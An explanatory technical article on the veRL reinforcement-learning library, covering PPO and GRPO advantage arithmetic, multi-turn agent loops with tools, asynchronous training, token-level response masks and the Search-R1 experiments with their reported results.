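# Multi-turn, tool-use and agentic reinforcement learning with veRL

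## Reinforcement learning for language models that act over several turns

veRL is an open-source library for training large language models by reinforcement learning. A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and at each point it has a probability for every token that might come next. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities by trial. The model attempts a task, a rule or a second model scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. These methods had their first large successes on tasks with a single answer, such as mathematics problems. Agents are harder to train. A model that uses a search engine or works its way through a web shop has to act, read what comes back and act again, often many times before anyone can tell whether it succeeded.

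veRL's developers, who write the name verl (for Volcano Engine Reinforcement Learning), describe the library as the open-source version of HybridFlow, a system that Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) presented in *HybridFlow*, a paper from ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong. Training of this kind can involve four large models at once, each spread over many graphics processors. HybridFlow gives a single controlling process the overall plan (generate, then score, then train) and leaves the heavy computation for each model to a group of workers that coordinate among themselves. A researcher can then change the algorithm in a few lines without touching the code that splits models across machines. Sheng and colleagues measured between 1.53 and 20.57 times the throughput of earlier systems, depending on the algorithm, the model size and the system they compared against.

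### One training step with a single answer

Reinforcement learning can train a language model on mathematics problems with known answers. The model being trained is called the *policy* because it assigns probabilities to the next token or action. In the *rollout* phase, the current policy generates several answers to the same prompt, which differ because the software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. A checking program gives each answer a *reward* of 1 if the final number is right and 0 if it is wrong. The trainer uses these rewards to compute an *advantage* for each answer, which measures how much better it did than a baseline. The update then makes tokens in answers with a positive advantage more probable and tokens in answers with a negative advantage less probable. The slightly changed policy then answers the next batch of prompts.

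Rollouts take a lot of compute, so trainers like to make more than one update from each batch. An example run in veRL's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* guide collects answers to 256 prompts and then updates on 64 prompts at a time. From the second update on, the policy differs slightly from the one that generated the answers. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) observed in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that repeated updates on the same data often change a policy so much that they wreck it.

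PPO computes a ratio for every token by dividing its probability under the current weights by its probability under the weights that generated it. The ratio starts at 1. With the usual clip range of 0.2, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage improves the training objective only until the ratio reaches 1.2. For a token with a negative advantage, lowering the probability helps only until the ratio reaches 0.8. The clipping is deliberately one-sided, so if a ratio has moved in the wrong direction, such as when a token with a positive advantage has become less probable, the objective still counts the full loss and the next update can correct it.

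Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, compared with −0.39 with no limit, although a very low score on one task made that second average negative. The networks were tiny by present standards and controlled simulated bodies, so the results give little direct evidence about language models. veRL still uses 0.2 as its default clip range.

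PPO usually takes its advantages from a *critic*, a second model that predicts, at every point in the text, how much reward is still to come. An attempt that does better than the critic predicted has a positive advantage. Because the prediction can change from one token to the next, a critic can in principle separate a good step from a bad one inside the same answer. But *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, notes that the critic is typically about as large as the policy, and that it is hard to train a critic to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a reward.

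### GRPO and the four-attempt example

GRPO drops the critic and lets the answers to one prompt serve as each other's baseline. If the answers in a group have rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where mean(r) and std(r) are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in that group. Every token of the answer gets this same value. The clipped ratio stays as in PPO. GRPO also adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

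Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update pushes up every token of the first and last attempts and pushes down every token of the middle two, with equal force. Anyone who checks these figures against veRL's source code will get ±0.87 instead. The code calls a PyTorch function that by default computes the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of attempts and comes out at 0.58 here. The difference is harmless, since it rescales all four numbers alike. The other possible outcomes for a group of four look like this:

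| Successes out of four | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | The same two values in veRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | none, 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +1.50, −0.50 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.87, −0.87 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.50, −1.50 |
| 4 | 0 | none | 0, none |

A lone success is reinforced more strongly than one success among several, which seems sensible. But when nearly every attempt in a group has the same outcome, the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it gives the one exceptional attempt a great deal of weight, whether it reflects skill or luck. veRL's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* guide documents a setting that turns the division off.

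The top and bottom rows matter more for agents. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update apart from the KL penalty. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), which applies GRPO to formal theorem proving, collects only samples with nonzero advantages in a buffer and updates the model once the buffer is full. This gives each update a full buffer of useful samples, but the compute spent on the uninformative groups is still wasted.

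GRPO mainly saves memory. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the trainer no longer has to hold a value model (the critic) alongside the policy and the reference model. But practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO, because the whole signal comes from comparing samples within the group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question. This trade-off works well for short answers to mathematics problems, but it looks less attractive when every sample is a long session with outside tools.

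*DeepSeekMath* reports that such training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. With several answers sampled per question, the majority answer was right more often than before training, but the chance that at least one answer was right did not improve. Training seems to have made the model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. This fits the arithmetic above, because GRPO has nothing to reinforce in a group with no successes.

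### One question over three turns

Suppose a model with access to a search engine is asked in which year the university where Alan Turing took a doctorate first admitted women as undergraduates. The stored answer is 1969. In its first *turn*, the model reasons briefly and writes a query about Turing's doctorate between two markers. Software outside the model detects the closing marker, halts generation, runs the query and inserts the retrieved passages into the text. These passages identify the university as Princeton. The model continues from this longer text, and in its second turn it writes a query about the first women undergraduates at Princeton, which retrieves more passages. In the third turn it writes 1969 between a pair of answer markers, and a program compares this with the stored answer and gives a reward of 1. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this format. A *trajectory*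 is the full record of an attempt, which here includes the question, the model's three stretches of text, the two sets of passages and the reward.

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the move from single-turn to multi-turn training as a change of objective. Single-turn training maximises the expected value of R(x, y), the reward for a response y to a prompt x. Multi-turn training maximises the expected value of R(τ), the total reward over a trajectory τ, part of which comes from an environment whose replies may be random. GRPO's formula carries over as is, with one reward per trajectory instead of one per answer, but the practical conditions for using it differ.

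The model cannot continue an attempt until the search engine responds. veRL used to generate text for a whole batch together, which suits single answers. When the model uses tools, some attempts in the batch are waiting for passages while others are ready to continue. In January 2026 the veRL team wrote that this batch mode had become insufficient for interactive tasks. Version 0.7 replaced it with model servers, which take requests from individual attempts as they arrive, and an agent loop, the user's code that alternates between calling the model and calling the tools.

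Attempts also finish at very different times. One attempt at the Turing question might guess 1969 from memory in a few dozen tokens, while another searches six times and reads pages of text. Attempts in games and simulations can be longer still. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) cites episodes of up to 50 steps and more than 20,000 tokens in ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks in a simulated home. If training waits for every attempt in the batch, as the strict form of these algorithms requires, a few slow attempts can leave most of the processors idle.

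Unequal trajectory lengths distort the update as well as the schedule. The original form of GRPO averages over the tokens in each trajectory, then over the trajectories. Every trajectory therefore has the same weight, and a token in a 4,000-token trajectory has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 400-token one. veRL by default averages over all tokens together, which gives the longer trajectory ten times the weight of the shorter one. The library's GRPO guide warns that the original version may be unstable when the model reasons at length. The difference between the two methods grows as trajectory lengths become more unequal.

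In a single answer, the model writes every token after the prompt, but a large part of the Turing trajectory may be encyclopedia text. If the trainer treated the whole trajectory as model output, a successful attempt would train the model to reproduce the retrieved passages, and a failed attempt would train it to avoid them. The trainer therefore needs a response mask, a list of ones and zeros marking which tokens the model wrote, so that the update can skip the rest.

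The remaining difficulty is *credit assignment*, working out which of many actions deserve credit for the final reward. Suppose four attempts at the Turing question again earn 1, 0, 0 and 1. If the first attempt wastes a query on Turing's school days before finding the answer, every token the model wrote, including the wasted query, gets an advantage of +1. If the second attempt finds Princeton immediately but misreads a date in the later passages, its good first query gets −1, the same as the misreading. Over enough attempts such errors partly cancel, since good queries should appear more often in trajectories that succeed. But the averaging needs more attempts when more actions share one reward, and each attempt now takes far more compute than a short answer did.

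Scoring the intermediate steps would help. *DeepSeekMath* tried this for mathematics, using a second model to rate each reasoning step and giving each token the sum of the normalised ratings from its own step onward. In an experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this worked better than a single reward at the end. However, the method needs a reliable judge of partial work, and it is not obvious who or what should decide whether a search query was good before the final answer is known.

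Three projects built on veRL address different parts of these problems. Search-R1 (Jin et al., March 2025) leaves retrieved passages out of the update because the model did not write them. RAGEN (Wang et al., April 2025) examines how training on whole-trajectory rewards breaks down over many turns and which groups of attempts are still worth learning from. verl-agent (Feng et al., May 2025) addresses credit assignment with GiGPO, an algorithm that compares different actions the model took from the same state.

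## How veRL runs agents and tools during training

The time veRL loses while attempts wait for tools depends on how it uses its inference engine, a program such as vLLM or SGLang that generates text from a model quickly. *Flexible and Efficient Reinforcement Learning Library for LLM Reasoning and Tool Calling* (Guo, 2025) contrasts a synchronous engine, which returns a whole batch of outputs together, with an asynchronous server, which returns each output once it is finished.

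### Why batch generation wastes GPU time

Suppose a few hundred attempts at questions like the Turing one run side by side, each with three turns of writing and two searches in between. A turn normally takes 5 seconds to write and a search takes 1 second, but in every round one attempt takes 30 seconds to write its turn and another waits 10 seconds for its search. A batch engine waits for every attempt to finish writing before it starts the searches, and for every search to finish before it starts the next turn, so the batch takes 30 + 10 + 30 + 10 + 30 = 110 seconds. The graphics processors (GPUs) are idle during the 20 seconds of searching and nearly idle while the slowest attempt finishes writing each turn.

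If no attempt had to wait for the others, an ordinary one would finish in 17 seconds and one with a single slow turn would finish in 42 seconds. The whole batch would finish in 42 seconds, as long as no attempt had more than one slow turn and the engine's speed did not depend on its load.

A server makes this possible by accepting requests from individual attempts. Each request contains the text of one attempt so far, and the engine adds that text to the others it is already generating. The GPUs still work on many texts at once, which they need to do to be efficient, but when one attempt pauses for a search, another takes its place. According to verl's *Agentic RL Training* guide, the code that runs the attempts works similarly. It uses coroutines, which are Python functions that let other code run while they wait, so a single process can keep many attempts going.

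A server is also more practical because most agent software is built to send requests to a network address, according to jhinpan, a contributor who worked on server-based rollouts for veRL. A batch engine has no such address, so developers had to fake one or rebuild their agents inside the training code.

The server removes some of the waiting, but the 42-second attempt still delays the update if the trainer waits for every attempt to finish.

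### One training step

GRPO compares a group of attempts at the same question. If a batch has 256 questions and each needs four attempts, the trainer makes four copies of each question and then distributes them among the workers. veRL has used this order since version 0.5 because it lets attempts at the same question go to different workers, which spreads the load more evenly.

verl's *Agent Loop* page describes what happens next:

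1. A manager process wakes the model servers and copies the latest weights to them. The copying is necessary because the training software and the inference engine each hold the model in their own form.
2. The manager splits the batch into chunks and sends one chunk to each worker. With eight workers, each receives 128 of the 1,024 attempts.
3. Each worker starts a separate agent loop for every attempt and runs all of its loops concurrently.
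4. When a loop needs text from the model, a client sends the request to the server that has the fewest requests at that moment. All later turns of the same attempt go to the same server.
5. When the last loop has finished, the manager gathers the results for the trainer. The servers clear their working memory and move their weights out of the GPUs into ordinary memory.

Keeping an attempt on one server saves computation. While generating text, an engine keeps a KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token it has processed. The server that handled the first turn can reuse these results in the second, whereas a different server would have to process the question, the first query and the retrieved passages from the beginning. However, veRL balances the load only at the first turn, so a server that happens to receive several very long attempts keeps them.

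The last step is needed because training and generation take turns on the same GPUs. Training needs memory for weights, gradients and optimizer state, and generation needs memory for the cache. jhinpan calls the swap through ordinary memory inelegant, but it avoids having to buy twice as much GPU memory.

### The agent loop and its tools

To train a new kind of agent, a researcher writes a single method, `run`. It receives the prompt and the sampling settings, and can then do anything, such as call the model, query a database, play a move in a game or ask the model to reconsider its answer. It returns the prompt tokens, all the tokens that followed, and the response mask. The loop exchanges token IDs with the server instead of text, which is very important for the update. The veRL developers deliberately left the definition of tools out of this interface, so it can support both a simulated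 home and a search engine.

veRL comes with two loops. The single-turn loop sends the prompt to the model once and returns the answer, which is enough for ordinary mathematics training. The tool loop follows the pattern known as ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. It runs whatever tool calls it finds in the model's output and stops when the model answers without calling a tool or reaches the turn limit. A field named "agent_name" in each row of the training data selects the loop, so one dataset can contain both kinds of task. Early in training a model often writes malformed tool calls. veRL then prints a decoding error, which its developers tell users to regard as normal.

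veRL's *Multi-turn Rollout Support* guide describes two ways to define a tool. The first, for tools that must keep state during an attempt, is a Python class with methods to create the tool, execute a call and release it afterwards. For example, if the model writes a file in a code sandbox in its second turn and runs it in its third, both calls must reach the same sandbox, and no other attempt should have access to the file. veRL therefore gives each attempt its own instance of the tool and shuts it down at the end. The developer also describes the tool's name and arguments in a configuration file, and this description becomes part of the model's input.

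For a tool with no memory, the developer only has to write an ordinary Python function and put `@function_tool` above it. veRL generates the tool's description for the model from the function's type annotations and docstring. The guide's example takes a city name and always returns 17.3 degrees and drizzle. If an annotation or an argument's description is missing, veRL does not register the function, which is better than training a model on a tool with an incomplete description. Blocking functions run in a separate thread, so one slow call does not stall the other attempts.

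The guide's other example, a calculator, passes the model's text to Python's eval function with the built-in functions removed. That is fine for a demonstration, but there are well-known ways around the restriction, so such a tool should run in a sandbox during real training.

Both kinds of tool can return a reward along with their reply, so a researcher can score intermediate steps. The researcher still has to decide how much reward a step, such as a good search query, should get.

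### How the design developed

veRL supported several turns before it had an agent loop, and developers of SGLang did much of the early work. verl first offered SGLang as an engine in early 2025, as a preview that ran on a single machine. The SGLang group went on to work on multi-turn training, server-based generation and the interruption of unfinished attempts, and it developed the multi-turn work with OpenBMB and Tsinghua University. jhinpan's account gives the reasoning behind the server. A model that goes back and forth with an environment needs a server anyway, so the server might as well become the main way of generating text. veRL's multi-turn guide still uses SGLang in its basic configuration and has a section on search tools.

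The agent loop appeared as an alpha feature in version 0.4.2 and as a beta in version 0.5, which verl's release notes (2025) date to 23 July. It replaced an earlier component named ChatScheduler. The papers on Search-R1, RAGEN and verl-agent all appeared before the agent loop, so their original experiments cannot have used it. Their results are evidence about training methods, but provide little evidence about how well veRL's current agent loop works.

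Version 0.6 of verl (2025), released on 15 October, turned both engines, SGLang and vLLM, into proper servers. SGLang moved to its own process, while the part of vLLM that runs the model temporarily stayed in the trainer's process. verl's *v0.7 release* (2026), dated 5 January, removed the old batch mode. Since then, even single-answer training has gone through the servers.

Version 0.8 followed later in 2026 and lets one agent loop return several trajectories. (The agent loop documentation, last updated in July 2025, still gives the limit as one.) This helps with agents that summarise their history when it grows too long, or that start helper agents with their own prompts. In both cases, no single continuous text contains everything the model read and wrote, so a single trajectory would leave something out. The same release added the simpler function tools and a new route for moving data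 between components, which made training with images and video up to twice as fast on 128 GPUs. A fully asynchronous trainer using the same route was planned for the next version, according to the release notes. The Python package index now lists verl 0.9.1.

### Training while the model is still generating

veRL uses the name synchronous training for the strict form of PPO and GRPO, in which the trainer waits for the whole batch. It is the simplest arrangement and the closest to the published algorithms.

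One-step-behind training splits the GPUs into two groups. While one group trains on the current batch, the other generates the next batch with the weights from the step before. The verl project reports a 20–40% gain in efficiency, depending on the configuration, from a small experiment that accompanied version 0.5. The two groups still have to synchronize after every batch, so one very slow attempt can delay both.

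Fully asynchronous training makes generation and training less dependent on each other. verl's *Recipe* for it comes from developers at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. A generator places each finished sample (one prompt with all its attempts) in a queue, and a trainer takes samples as they arrive. After a fixed number of updates, the trainer sends new weights to the generator.

Without a limit, a fast generator would fill the queue with attempts from ever older weights. The recipe therefore has a staleness threshold, s. Between two transfers of weights, the generator may produce at most

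(1 + s) × N − L

samples, where N is the number the trainer uses in that time and L is the number of stale samples generated in excess during the previous interval. In most of Meituan's experiments N was 512 and s was 0.5, so the generator could begin with up to 768 samples. If 256 of these were surplus when the new weights arrived, the next limit was 512. A threshold of 0 gives synchronous training, and a threshold of 1 is roughly the same as running one step behind. The developers recommend staying below 1.

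Some attempts are still running when new weights arrive. The generator can wait for them to finish, which brings back some of the idle time, or it can use *partial rollouts*, where it interrupts the attempts, saves them, loads the new weights and resumes each one where it stopped. If the interruption comes while the model is writing its second query about Princeton, the old weights generate the beginning of the query and the new weights generate the rest. A tool call already under way finishes before the attempt is interrupted.

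Meituan's developers compared this with synchronous training on the same number of GPUs. The first four rows below cover 400 training steps on math problems without tools, and the last covers 200 steps in which the model could call a code sandbox over up to 16 turns. Accuracy is the final score on problems from AIME, an American math competition.

| Model | GPUs | Synchronous | Fully asynchronous | Speed-up | Accuracy, synchronous | Accuracy, asynchronous |
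|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32 | 89 h 5 min | 33 h 26 min | 2.66 | 24.5% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64 | 41 h 32 min | 21 h 40 min | 1.92 | 23.3% | 34.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 128 | 40 h 48 min | 17 h 22 min | 2.35 | 29.6% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 128 | 59 h 39 min | 34 h 41 min | 1.72 | 32.1% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with code sandbox | 32 | 22 h 28 min | 14 h 4 min | 1.60 | 20.6% | 20.4% |

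With synchronous training, going from 64 to 128 GPUs saved only 44 minutes out of more than 41 hours for the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Extra GPUs hardly help when most of them are idle until a few long answers finish. Overlapping the two phases avoids this problem.

In the sandbox test, the trainer waited about 41 seconds per step for generation instead of 228. But each update took 180 seconds instead of 112 because only half of the GPUs were training, so the overall speedup was a fairly modest 1.6x. The test also used a staleness threshold of 1, which is higher than the developers recommend.

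The accuracy columns rule out a large loss from stale attempts, but not a small one. AIME has only 30 problems a year, and scores vary widely within a single run. The synchronous run on 64 GPUs, for example, peaked at 33.7% and ended at 23.3%.

A further experiment on 128 GPUs measured where the gain came from. Letting the trainer start on the first samples while others were still being generated, with no stale samples allowed, cut the time from 40 h 48 min to 25 h 53 min. Adding partial rollouts and a threshold of 0.1 cut it to just under 20 hours. Thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 both took a little over 17 hours, so raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 gave no further speedup. The developers suspect that changes in answer length late in training made the runs unstable, but they say this needs more analysis. Other systems tolerate much older samples. *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu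 and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a model learned to use tools at a lag of 64 weight versions.

### Uni-Agent and long coding tasks

Uni-Agent, released in May 2026, is the veRL project's framework for agents that work through long tasks. Developers can connect an existing agent program to it instead of rewriting the program as an agent loop. For each coding attempt, Uni-Agent starts a sandbox where the model can read files, run commands and edit code. It then computes a reward for the task and returns the token record to veRL. The published runs allowed up to 100 turns and a context of 128,000 tokens.

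Some of these attempts run a few quick commands and others run long test suites, so Uni-Agent's *Agent Reinforcement Learning* guide recommends fully asynchronous training. In a 200-step comparison on eight machines with A100 GPUs, partial rollouts cut training time from 95.6 to 45.8 hours, while the share of tasks solved on a single try stayed within a narrow range.

Uni-Agent's *RL Training* page gives three results. R2E-Gym and SWE-reBench are collections of software-engineering tasks with environments where the agent can run the code. GSPO is similar to GRPO but computes the clipped ratio for a whole response instead of for each token.

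| Model | Training tasks | Algorithm | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | R2E-Gym | GSPO | 22.2 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct | R2E-Gym | GSPO | 46.2 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-reBench | GRPO | 53.8 | 59.2 |

Uni-Agent's *Benchmark* section labels these "reference results, not a controlled leaderboard" because model sizes, settings, hardware and code versions differed between runs. The first two rows are the closest to a fair comparison, since they share a training set, an algorithm and the main limits. The general-purpose model gained 14.6 points and the coding model 5.8, but the general-purpose model still finished 9.4 points below the coding model's starting score. Much of its larger gain may have come from learning skills the coding model already had, such as navigating a repository and using the tools correctly. Testing this would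 take a run in which the general-purpose model first learned those skills from worked examples.

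## Token records, masked tool output and Search-R1

veRL's own agent loops keep the token IDs of a conversation, the numbers that identify tokens in the model's vocabulary. Most agent software stores the conversation as text instead. A trainer could turn that text back into tokens afterwards, but they may differ from the tokens the model generated, and the probability ratio in PPO and GRPO only makes sense for the generated ones.

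### How saved text becomes different tokens

Most words can be divided into tokens in more than one way. In an example from vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, a model generates "HAVING" as H and AVING, but the tokenizer later divides the same text into HAV and ING. If the attempt succeeded, the trainer then raises the probability of HAV, a token the model never generated.

Tool parsers change the text itself. A parser moves the tool call out of the message into a separate field and leaves the remaining text. When the software puts the message back together, the result may not match what the model wrote. Parsers can also alter the spacing or repair a malformed call. According to vLLM, a repair hides the model's mistake from the trainer, so training cannot correct it.

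The chat template, the code that turns a list of messages into the single text a model reads, can also change the record. Some templates delete earlier reasoning to save space. The template of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen group, keeps the reasoning only in the model's last message. A record of the Turing question rebuilt with this template would lose the reasoning before its two search queries, and the trainer would reinforce the queries without it. Qwen3's template deletes only the reasoning before the last user message, so it removes less when a single question leads to several searches.

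verl's *Agent Loop* page reports that when the developers applied the chat template to the finished conversation and trained on the result, PPO did not converge, even with a single turn. They call this recent experience that is still open to investigation. *AT²PO* (2026) compared the two kinds of record while training Qwen3-4B to search, and traced the instability mainly to re-encoded text.

Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how much an update changes when the same text is split into different tokens. On three-digit addition with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, they split about one token in 25 into two pieces. This moved the update 0.556 times as far as using a different batch did. But when they decoded and re-encoded ordinary attempts, at most 5.2% of the attempts and 0.08% of the tokens changed. In training on grade-school mathematics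 problems, runs with the original tokens finished ahead of runs with a tenth of the tokens split in 14 of 18 pairs, but the average lead was 1.6 percentage points and its confidence interval included zero.

Changes to the text were much more common in the cases Dong and Qin constructed. Reapplying a chat template preserved the text in only two of six conversations, and rewriting a tool call preserved it in none of nine. So a complete failure to converge seems more likely to come from altered text than from a few oddly divided words. *AT²PO* attributes the failure to re-encoding equivalent text, which is some evidence against this. The two experiments used different tasks, and neither tested the causes separately in an agent that calls tools.

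### Keeping the original tokens

veRL's main remedy is for the agent loop and the model server to exchange token IDs, which go straight into the record. The loop still decodes a copy into text so that a parser can find the search query, but the copy never goes to the trainer. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* reduces this to one rule, which is never to re-encode tokens you have decoded.

Many existing agent programs can only exchange messages, but the server can record the token IDs for them. vLLM 0.10.2 and later can return token IDs alongside the text. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes another training framework, in which the server saves the IDs after every completion and overrides any that the agent supplies.

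A search result arrives as text and must be tokenized. veRL's *Multi-turn Rollout Support* guide describes how to tokenize only what each message adds. veRL applies the chat template to the conversation without the new message, applies it again with the message, and encodes only the text that the second version adds at the end. This fails if the template deletes old reasoning, because the earlier part of the conversation changes too. For such models, veRL instead starts from a fixed conversation of one system message and one user message, and encodes only what the new message adds to it.

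Small errors can still occur at the boundary between turns. A template might put a line break after the marker that ends a turn, while the model stops at the marker. If veRL uses the wrong rules for a model, the line break will be missing from every record without causing a crash. The May 2026 version of the guide describes a check for this. Before the first rollout, every worker runs a few fixed conversations through veRL's method and compares the turn boundaries with those in a complete rendering. By default, any difference stops the run. The older check ran at the end of each rollout, after the GPUs had done the work, and only printed a warning.

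It is still unclear whether a model's old reasoning should stay in its context in later turns. veRL keeps it by default, during both rollout and training. Long reasoning can then fill the context window after a few turns. The model's context may also differ in production, where the standard template deletes the old reasoning that was always present in training. A setting makes rollouts use the production template instead. This saves space, but the training record then contains the full reasoning while the model's context during rollout does not. The developers write that they are still evaluating the impact. Version 0.8 supports several trajectories per attempt, which might fix this mismatch by giving each turn its own exact record, but the trainer would have to process much of the same text repeatedly.

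### A worked mask

With the right tokens in the record, the trainer still has to know which ones the model wrote. Suppose the model generates 5 tokens, a tool returns 4, and the model generates 3 more. The response mask is

1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1 1

The trainer multiplies each token's loss by its entry in the mask, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the mask, which is 8. If each of the model's 8 tokens has a loss of 0.6, the average is 4.8 / 8 = 0.6. Dividing by all 12 tokens would give 0.4. If the tool had returned 400 tokens, dividing by the full length would give about 0.01, so a long search result would shrink the update to almost nothing.

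The masked tokens are still in the model's context when it generates its last three tokens, so they affect the probabilities of those tokens.

### How Search-R1 trains a model to search

*PaperSearchQA* (2026) names Search-R1 and a similar project, R1-Searcher, as the first open search agents for question answering trained by reinforcement learning on the final answer alone. Search-R1's prompt instructs the model to reason whenever it gets new information and to put any query between search tags and its final answer between answer tags. The prompt allows unlimited searches, but the software limits their number.

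The loop works as in the Turing example. After each query, the software inserts the three best passages between information tags. If the model stops without giving a query or an answer, the software adds a sentence saying that the action was incorrect and that the model should rethink.

Each pass through this loop counts as one action, and the limit is four. In the published algorithm, answering also uses an action, so a model can search at most three times and still answer. That is enough for the Turing question, which takes two searches.

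In one of the paper's examples, the question is where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. A model trained without search guesses Beyoncé and answers Houston. The Search-R1 model looks up the perfume and finds Britney Spears, then looks up her birthplace and finds McComb, Mississippi. It then runs a third search on McComb, although it already has the answer. Jin and colleagues interpret this as self-verification, but it could also be a habit that the reward doesn't penalize.

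The training objective is the clipped one from PPO with the mask added. For one attempt y it is

(1 / Σ I(yₜ)) × Σ I(yₜ) × min(ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aₜ)

where I(yₜ) is 1 if the model wrote token t and 0 if the token came from a retrieved passage, ρₜ is the probability ratio, Aₜ is the advantage and ε is 0.2. Both sums run over the whole attempt. In the GRPO version, the mask also covers the KL penalty.

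The reward is the same comparison with the stored answer, known as exact match. It ignores the quality of the queries and the reasoning, and a correct answer in different words can get 0. But no second model judges the answers, so the policy cannot learn to exploit one.

### What search training added

Jin and colleagues trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, each as a base model (trained only to predict text) and as an instruct model (trained further to follow instructions). The search engine searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The training questions came from Natural Questions (NQ), which mostly asks for single facts, and HotpotQA, where answers depend on several documents. They tested the models on both of these and on TriviaQA, PopQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle. Training ran for 500 steps with PPO on eight H100 GPUs.

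The table gives the average share of exact matches over the seven test sets. Ordinary retrieval means a single search with the original question and no training.

| Method | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.134 | 0.181 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 0.270 | 0.304 |
| Reinforcement learning without search, base | 0.229 | 0.276 |
| Search-R1, base | 0.303 | 0.431 |
| Search-R1, instruct | 0.325 | 0.385 |

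At 7B, combining training and search clearly beats using either one alone. The gain is smaller at 3B, where the base model did worse on Bamboogle with search than without it (0.088 against 0.224), although that set has only 125 questions.

Search-R1's headline gains of 41% for the 7B model and 20% for the 3B model are relative to ordinary retrieval. They use the higher-scoring variant at each size, which was the base model at 7B and the instruct model at 3B. The other variants would give gains of 27% and 12%. A researcher who has to choose a variant before seeing the test scores should expect a gain between the two figures for that model size.

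Removing the mask lowered the 7B base model's average from 0.431 to 0.343. The 3B base model's average fell from 0.303 to 0.262, though it did slightly better without the mask on MuSiQue and Bamboogle. This is good evidence for masking, especially since there is a clear reason to expect the effect. The 7B model still beat ordinary retrieval without the mask, so masking accounts for only part of Search-R1's advantage.

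The 7B base model scored highest with three passages per search, at 0.431, compared with 0.375 for one and 0.400 for five. Jin and colleagues suspect that a single passage misses the answer too often and that five bring in too much irrelevant text.

### PPO, GRPO and the format reward

Jin and colleagues also conclude that PPO and GRPO reach comparable final performance, although GRPO learns faster and its reward can collapse late in training. Their final scores are close for three of the four models, with GRPO ahead by about 0.01. But on the 7B base model, which produced the headline 41% result, PPO scored 0.431 and GRPO 0.350, a gap too large to call comparable.

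The group size may be part of the problem. The 7B base model scored 0.350 with five attempts per question, 0.363 with three, and 0.410 with one. The usual GRPO formula would give a single attempt an advantage of zero. The paper instead treats this case as REINFORCE, an older algorithm that in its simplest form uses the reward itself as the advantage.

Two months later, a follow-up by Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, narrowed the gap. It added a reward for using the tags correctly. For 7B models, a wrong answer in the correct format earned 0.4, a right answer in the wrong format earned 0.6, and a right answer in the correct format still earned 1.

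| Starting model | PPO, answer only | GRPO, answer only | PPO, with format | GRPO, with format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 0.303 | 0.312 | 0.389 | 0.382 |
| 3B instruct | 0.325 | 0.336 | 0.334 | 0.319 |
| 7B base | 0.431 | 0.350 | 0.434 | 0.420 |
| 7B instruct | 0.385 | 0.396 | 0.370 | 0.378 |
| 14B base | 0.479 | 0.462 | 0.459 | 0.491 |
| 14B instruct | 0.433 | 0.446 | 0.456 | 0.471 |

The 7B base gap shrank from 0.081 to 0.014, almost entirely because GRPO improved. One likely reason is that the format reward gives GRPO a way to compare answers when every answer in a group is wrong. The 3B base model gained even more. The original paper left out a format reward because the trained models already seemed to follow the structure well, which now looks like a mistake for small base models. However, results got worse in four of the twelve comparisons.

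Adding a reward of 0.1 when the retrieved passages contained the correct answer but the model's final answer was wrong did not help. PPO's score fell from 0.389 to 0.340 at 3B and from 0.434 to 0.419 at 7B, while GRPO's changed by at most 0.01. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model already learns to write useful queries from the reward for its final answer. However, their test of a good search was crude, since a useful first query about Turing's doctorate might not retrieve the correct answer, 1969.

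The search engine used in training made a large difference. When it returned random passages, the 7B base model learned to stop searching and scored 0.241. With BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, the model searched increasingly often and scored 0.352. With E5, which compares meanings and was the engine in the original experiments, it scored 0.430. Switching engines after training also worked well. Replacing E5 with Google raised the E5-trained model's score on Bamboogle from 0.424 to 0.560.

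### Later tests

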